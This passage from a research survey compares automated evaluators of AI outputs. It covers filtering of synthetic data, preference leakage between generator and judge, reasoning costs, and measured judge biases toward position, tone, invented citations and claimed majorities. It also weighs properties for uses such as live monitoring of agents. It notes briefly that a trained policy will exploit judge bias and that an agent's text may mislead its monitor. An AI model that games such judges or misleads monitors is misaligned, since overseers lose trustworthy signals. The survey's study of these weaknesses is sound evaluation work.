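In the advert task, the synthetic data made results worse until FROST filtered it. The changes are small, but Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies of advert systems in which a change of 0.02% counts as significant. The image column gives results for pictures from Stable Diffusion. With two other image generators, FROST's gain over using all the synthetic data was smaller, at about 0.6 points. Two methods that chose images for their resemblance to real ones did about as well as random selection.

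Training on the highest-scoring batches raised image accuracy faster at first, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for batches with moderate scores. FROST also needs real examples and access to the model's gradients, so a developer with no real data cannot use it.

### Losing variety

A filter that scores examples one at a time cannot detect repetition. If the generator writes the same excellent question 1,000 times, every copy gets a top score.

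A filter can also reduce variety by rejecting some topics more than others. If it keeps 90% of questions about flat tyres and 30% of those about gears, an equal mix becomes three to one. Difficult topics are the most likely to lose examples, because both the generator and the evaluator make more mistakes on them. PADMÉ's repeated attempts partly prevent this, raising the share of planned tasks with an accepted pair from 68% to 89%, although the added pairs are probably less reliable.

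Developers therefore need to evaluate the dataset as a whole. One measure of its variety is the average distance between each request and its nearest neighbour, after a model has converted the requests into points in space. Yin and colleagues normally gave GPT-4o a different persona for each request, such as a particular kind of biologist. Without personas, the average distance fell from 0.497 to 0.023, and the trained model's win rate fell from 31.0% to 13.8%. The requests also became much easier, so repetition was not the only cause of the lower win rate. More variety is not always better, since the Magpie-Pro dataset scored 0.598 but the model trained on it was weaker.

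Distance does not show which topics are missing. To find them, Davidson and colleagues assign each example to a category and calculate the share of categories the dataset covers at each level of detail. A set of cat stories might cover every broad type of cat but few individual breeds.

### When the generator, filter and final judge are related

If one model writes the examples and also filters them, it may accept examples that reflect its own misunderstandings. In PADMÉ, gpt-oss-120b wrote the steering instructions and was also the second judge, which caught only two of the 18 invalid pairs it judged. Its double role may be one reason, though the first judge had probably removed the easier cases.

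A relationship between the generator and the final judge is harder to notice because it makes the results look better. A model trained on another model's writing picks up some of its style. If the final judge is the model that wrote the data, or a closely related model, it may reward that style. Researchers call this preference leakage. Unlike a judge's ordinary preference for its own model family, it can occur when the judge and the model it grades come from different companies and are connected only by the training data.

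PiKa is open to this objection. GPT-4o wrote the data, rated its difficulty and quality, and judged most of the final comparisons. In the comparisons it judged, the model trained on PiKa beat Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On six tests with known answers, the PiKa model averaged 63.5%, about the same as the Magpie-Pro model (63.2%) and below Meta's (67.4%). These results are compatible, since the six tests measure knowledge and reasoning rather than helpfulness, but the claimed improvement depends on the judges.

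Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini as judges, and PiKa still came first after adjustment for length. But both judges are from OpenAI, so they may share GPT-4o's preferences. When Llama-3-70B replaced GPT-4o in answering the same kind of expert-level requests, the win rate fell from 31.0% to 14.6%. This is slightly below the 15.4% for what appears to be an equally large sample of Magpie-Pro, which also came from Llama-3-70B. Yin and colleagues attribute the fall to worse answers, which is plausible for difficult requests, but a GPT judge that favours GPT-like writing would produce the same pattern.

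A developer could separate the two explanations by training one model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Llama's, then having people and judges from unrelated families compare them. If only the OpenAI judges strongly prefer the first model, preference leakage is the likely cause. For tasks with definite answers, testing on real data avoids the problem. Kazoom and colleagues had a Llama model write examples and had models from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba filter them, but they measured the classifier against human-written labels.

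## Which properties conflict, and which matter most for which use?

An evaluator used during training must judge thousands of outputs quickly, while one used for revision must give criticism detailed enough to act on. One evaluator would find it hard to do both well, because writing long criticisms is slow. Faster hardware or better-trained evaluators could remove this conflict. Other conflicts follow from the task itself and would remain however good evaluators became.

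Some desirable properties have drawbacks. A judge that grades without a reference answer often has only its own knowledge to rely on. An evaluator that reproduces human inconsistency can predict the results of an experiment with people, but AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators were a poor source of training feedback. Publishing a rubric lets people check a score, but it also lets developers tune their models to the rubric.

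Most of the conflicts that researchers have measured depend more on present methods.

### Written reasons and cost

Xu and colleagues kept FARE's reasoning short because an evaluator must give fast verdicts when it chooses among candidate answers or checks outputs during training. They also tested FARE without any written reasoning.

| Evaluator | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | When2Call | Average of five comparison benchmarks | ProcessBench |
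| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FARE-8B, with reasons | 55.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| FARE-8B, verdict only | 60.0 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| FARE-20B, with reasons | 64.3 | 90.5 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| FARE-20B, verdict only | 62.0 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 73.3 |

The smaller model judged better without writing a critique first. Without one, FARE-20B lost 11 points at finding the faulty step in a solution, but only half a point on average at comparisons, where a large gain on When2Call offset losses elsewhere. Xu and colleagues suspect that FARE-20B depends on reasoning because its starting model learned to reason before every answer. Even so, when FARE-20B chose among ten candidate answers, asking it for a critique changed the final accuracy by less than 2.5 points in all 24 combinations of benchmark and generating model.

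Reasoning can help a small model judge responses if it is trained to reason. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model both to name the better response at once and to reason first. Reasoning raised its score from 80.3 to 88.2 on RM-Bench and from 65.1 to 72.4 on JudgeBench. A hybrid version answers at once unless it is unsure which response is better and also puts an unusual amount of probability on irrelevant words, in which case it reasons. It was as accurate as reasoning every time and used 22.5% fewer tokens. It saved 39% on the easier RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where most cases needed reasoning.

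Whether extra reasoning helps a judge also depends on the subject. *SLMJury* (2026) describes an "overthinking effect", in which extra reasoning makes small judges less accurate, but on general tasks it made 8 of 13 judges more accurate. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B was 71.4% accurate when limited to ten tokens and 94.6% accurate when allowed more.

The table below shows what a million verdicts would cost at OpenAI's standard prices if each request were 1,000 tokens long.

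| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Verdict only (10 tokens) | Short explanation (300 tokens) | Long reasoning (2,000 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $105 | $250 | $1,100 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $1,050 | $2,500 | $11,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $10,500 | $25,000 | $110,000 |

Long reasoning costs about ten times as much as a bare verdict, and the largest model costs 100 times as much as the smallest. A long rubric is cheap by comparison because it is the same in every request, and OpenAI charges less for text it has already stored. Adding 2,000 tokens of rubric with Terra would cost $2,000 at the full price but only about $100 at the stored price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists a 40% discount on some models, including Terra and Luna, for work that can wait up to eight hours. This discount suits data filtering but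 not live monitoring.

The dollar figures will go out of date. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 and $1.20 (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). GPT-6 Luna now costs half that or less. The ratio between the columns has changed much less than the prices.

### Low cost and bias

Decision models such as Jev, which write no text, are cheaper still. At list prices, the million verdicts above would cost $42 with Jev and $20 with Perplexity's Decider. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, an October 2026 study by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, tested whether such models share the biases of ordinary judges. It compared eight decision models with five language models from 2026 and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which represent the judges of 2024.

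Each judge chose the better of two responses. The researchers then changed something that should not matter, such as the order, the tone, an invented citation, or a claim that 90% of people prefer one response. Because judges also change their minds at random, they sent each original prompt twice and calculated

bias = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change when the prompt is repeated

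A judge that changes 15% of its verdicts when the two responses swap positions, and 4% when the same comparison is repeated, has a position bias of 11 points. The researchers counted a bias only if it was clearly above 5 points. Only one of the 12 tests should have changed the verdict, because it broke the reasoning in the better response.

| | Decision models | Judges of 2026 | Judges of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
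| Position bias, in points | up to 24 | at most 6 | 21 and 37 |
| Same verdict when repeated | 90.5% to 100% | 90.7% to 98.2% | 95.4% and 95.9% |
| Cost of 1,000 verdicts | $0.02 to $0.20 | $0.31 to $7.28 | $0.68 and $7.31 |
| Seconds per verdict | 0.3 to 2.9 | 2.8 to 5.8 | 2.3 and 2.7 |

Each of the eight decision models was biased in three to eight of the tests, and all of them reacted to position and tone. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the responses less clear, so part of the fall could be a reasonable reaction.

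Decision models and the judges of 2026 differ mostly in which biases they have, although Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the decision models are more biased. A claimed majority swayed five of the eight decision models and none of the 2026 judges, but all five 2026 judges penalised a good response for padding, compared with only three decision models. Averaged over all tests, the bias was 7.8 to 13.4 points for the decision models and 8.6 to 11.3 for the 2026 judges.

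Turning a language model into a decision model can make it more easily swayed by a claimed majority. Two of the decision models, Decider and Clef, started as Qwen3.8-27B. A claimed majority changed 26% of Decider's verdicts and 27% of Clef's beyond chance, compared with 6% of Qwen's. Qwen also wrote an explanation and the decision models did not, so the cause may be the lack of an explanation rather than the extra training.

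On questions about human preferences, the models' calibration error ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, and the better-calibrated models were no less biased. Low confidence still helped identify unstable verdicts in most tests, where altered prompts flipped 30% of verdicts given with under 60% confidence and 3% of those given with over 90%. But an emotional tone, or a citation attached to the better response, flipped even confident verdicts.

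Querying the evaluator with the responses in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes position bias completely. This doubles the cost, but a typical decision model queried twice would still be about 18 times cheaper than a typical 2026 judge queried once. Sensitivity to tone has no equally simple fix.

A developer might also let a decision model handle the easy cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using 5,003 human-labeled verdicts on single criteria. They compared two decision models, Jev and Decider, with three inexpensive language models on nine datasets, which gave 27 comparisons for each decision model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four comparisons and less accurate in four, while Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five.

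The combination saved money but hardly improved accuracy, beating the best single judge by at most 2.7 points even when the researchers chose the confidence cutoff with hindsight. The gain was small because both kinds of judge make the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric did not mention.

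### Written reasons and ranking accuracy

Scalar reward models don't explain their scores, but they often rank responses very well. The first two rows of this table come from the STEP-GRM paper by Chen and colleagues, and the other three come from Wu and colleagues.

| Evaluator | Writes reasons | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | no | 93.8 | 67.3 |
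| STEP-GRM-8B | yes | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | no | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, immediate verdict | no | 87.5 | 80.3 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, with reasoning | yes | 91.9 | 88.2 |

In the first two rows, the model that writes reasons is less accurate on ordinary pairs but better at the subtle differences in RM-Bench. Writing reasons may not be the cause, because the two models also differ in size, base model, training data and age. The third row shows that these other differences matter. Its newer scalar model has the same base as STEP-GRM and beats it on both benchmarks, after training on far more data (20 million annotations).

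The last two rows are a better test because they come from a single model. Reasoning improved both scores there. This is still not quite a comparison of scalar and generative models, because the immediate verdict compares two responses directly, while a scalar model scores each one separately.

Results for single subjects are also mixed. STEP-GRM's lead on RM-Bench comes almost entirely from mathematics (73.4 against 54.7) and code (64.2 against 53.2). But on the reasoning part of RewardBench, the older scalar model leads by 96.1 to 83.4. Size may matter too. *Think Twice* (2025) found that reasoning reward models overtook scalar ones only above 14 billion parameters, although the eight-billion-parameter Fast-Slow model has since done well. Small differences between papers mean little, since the same 70-billion-parameter scalar model scores 70.9 on RM-Bench in *Think Twice* and 73.8 in Wu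 and colleagues' table.

The choice of reward model made only a small difference in training. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to pick preferred responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results. Its average on two chat benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 48.8 with STEP-GRM-8B and to 47.1 with a Skywork scalar model.

### Generality and fit

An evaluator built for a single question can be very cheap. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs per query to grade search results. For example, one query asks for the founding date of the Salvation Army. Each program runs a few yes-or-no checks on every passage, such as whether it gives the date and whether it stays mostly on that subject, and a fixed formula turns the results into a grade. The method then averages the three programs' grades and rounds down.

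The table shows agreement with trained human assessors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. In the last two columns, Opus or the judge was also given 16 graded examples for each query.

| Collection | Programs | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | Programs, 16 examples | Sonnet, 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
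| News articles | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Covid-19 research | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and running them needs no more model calls. They become cheaper than Sonnet after about 200 to 350 documents, so with 10,000 documents they would be roughly 30 to 50 times cheaper. Obtaining the 16 examples is harder than it seems, because the researchers used the human grades to choose a balanced set.

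The programs work because each one handles only one query. A single program for all queries did worse than a simple word-based classifier, which scored 0.20 to 0.47 lower than the separate programs. The separate programs can also miss relevant passages that a judge would recognize. For a query about cold bridging, every program looked for a phrase such as "thermal bridge", so they all missed a passage that explained how heat and cold travel across anything in a wall that isn't insulation.

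Purpose-built checks have also been competitive with general judges on agents' work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested checks on the points where an agent commits to an action, using 120 labelled episodes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The checks passed none of 11 premature commitments and failed 2 of 55 fully correct episodes. None of six judge configurations, including GPT-5.6 Sol, was significantly better, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

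Specialised evaluators lose this advantage when the criterion changes. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested safety judges such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on custom criteria, including harm to a brand. The safety judges adapted less well than a general model of similar size, and ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing.

A specialized evaluator may not outperform a general one even on the task it was trained for. Xu and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, using different verifiers to check its answers against known ones. The model's accuracy was 9.4% higher, in relative terms, with the broader evaluator FARE-20B than with General-Verifier, a specialist trained on the same kind of problems. For a new field, a developer can start with a broad judge and adapt it. *JudgePanel* proposes adapting one with only 200 to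 500 human-labelled examples, from which the system generates the reasoning for further training.

### Properties that improve together

The same training can improve both an evaluator's reasons and its verdicts. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the four-billion-parameter STEP-GRM for its reasons as well as its choice of winner, its RewardBench score rose from 83.5 to 85.3 and its RM-Bench score from 73.2 to 74.0.

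Wu and colleagues found that training a model to give immediate verdicts also improved the verdicts it gave after reasoning. With reasoning, their eight-billion-parameter model scored 88.2 on RM-Bench if it had this training first and 83.4 if it did not. Later training in reasoning changed the accuracy of its immediate verdicts by less than a point.

Breadth can also make a judge more consistent. As FARE-8B trained on more of its varied data, the order of the responses affected it less. It gave the same verdict in both orders 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the model it started from.

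### Choosing properties for each use

In benchmark scoring, comparability matters more than speed. *GIM* (2026) found that changing the judge changed the ranking of models. It then estimated how lenient each of five judges was and corrected for it. After the correction, any one judge could place a new model within three ranks of its position under all five.

For live monitoring, speed and calibration matter most. A monitor can stop an agent from deleting the wrong files only if its verdict arrives before the deletion. Harmful actions are also rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 9 of them but flags 1% of the rest, only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are correct. Calibrated probabilities help the operator decide which alarms justify stopping the agent and which can wait for a person to review them.

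Every use requires accuracy and the ability to process the output's medium, so the table leaves out both properties. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Property | Benchmark scoring | Training signal | Revision | Data filtering | Live monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works without a reference answer | Dispensable: people can write references once and reuse them | Useful: many tasks have no known answer | Required: with a correct answer, there would be little to revise | Required: the examples are new | Required: nobody has graded the action yet |
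| Written reasons | Useful: people can examine disputed scores | Dispensable: the policy learns from the score | Required: the model must know what to change | Dispensable: the program only keeps or discards | Useful: a person has to act on the alarm |
| Criteria the user can change | Dispensable: scores are comparable only if criteria stay fixed | Useful: one evaluator can serve several goals | Required: each request has its own requirements | Useful: each dataset has its own standard | Useful: policies change |
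| Resistance to order, tone and other irrelevant features | Required: a bias can change the ranking | Required: the policy will exploit any bias | Useful: a false complaint can spoil an answer | Required: the new model learns shared errors | Required: the agent's text may mislead the monitor |
| Clear gaps between scores | Useful: similar models are easier to separate | Required: small gaps can make learning slow | Dispensable: the model acts on the text | Useful: a cutoff is easier to set | Useful: fewer cases are borderline |
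| Calibrated confidence | Useful: but human labels can correct the average | Useful: mainly if the probability is the reward | Useful: the model can ignore doubtful complaints | Useful: the developer can choose how strict to be | Required: most alarms may be false |
| Low cost and speed | Dispensable: test sets are small | Required: the evaluator scores every output | Useful: each answer needs only a few criticisms | Required for very large datasets, though verdicts can wait | Required: a late verdict cannot prevent harm |
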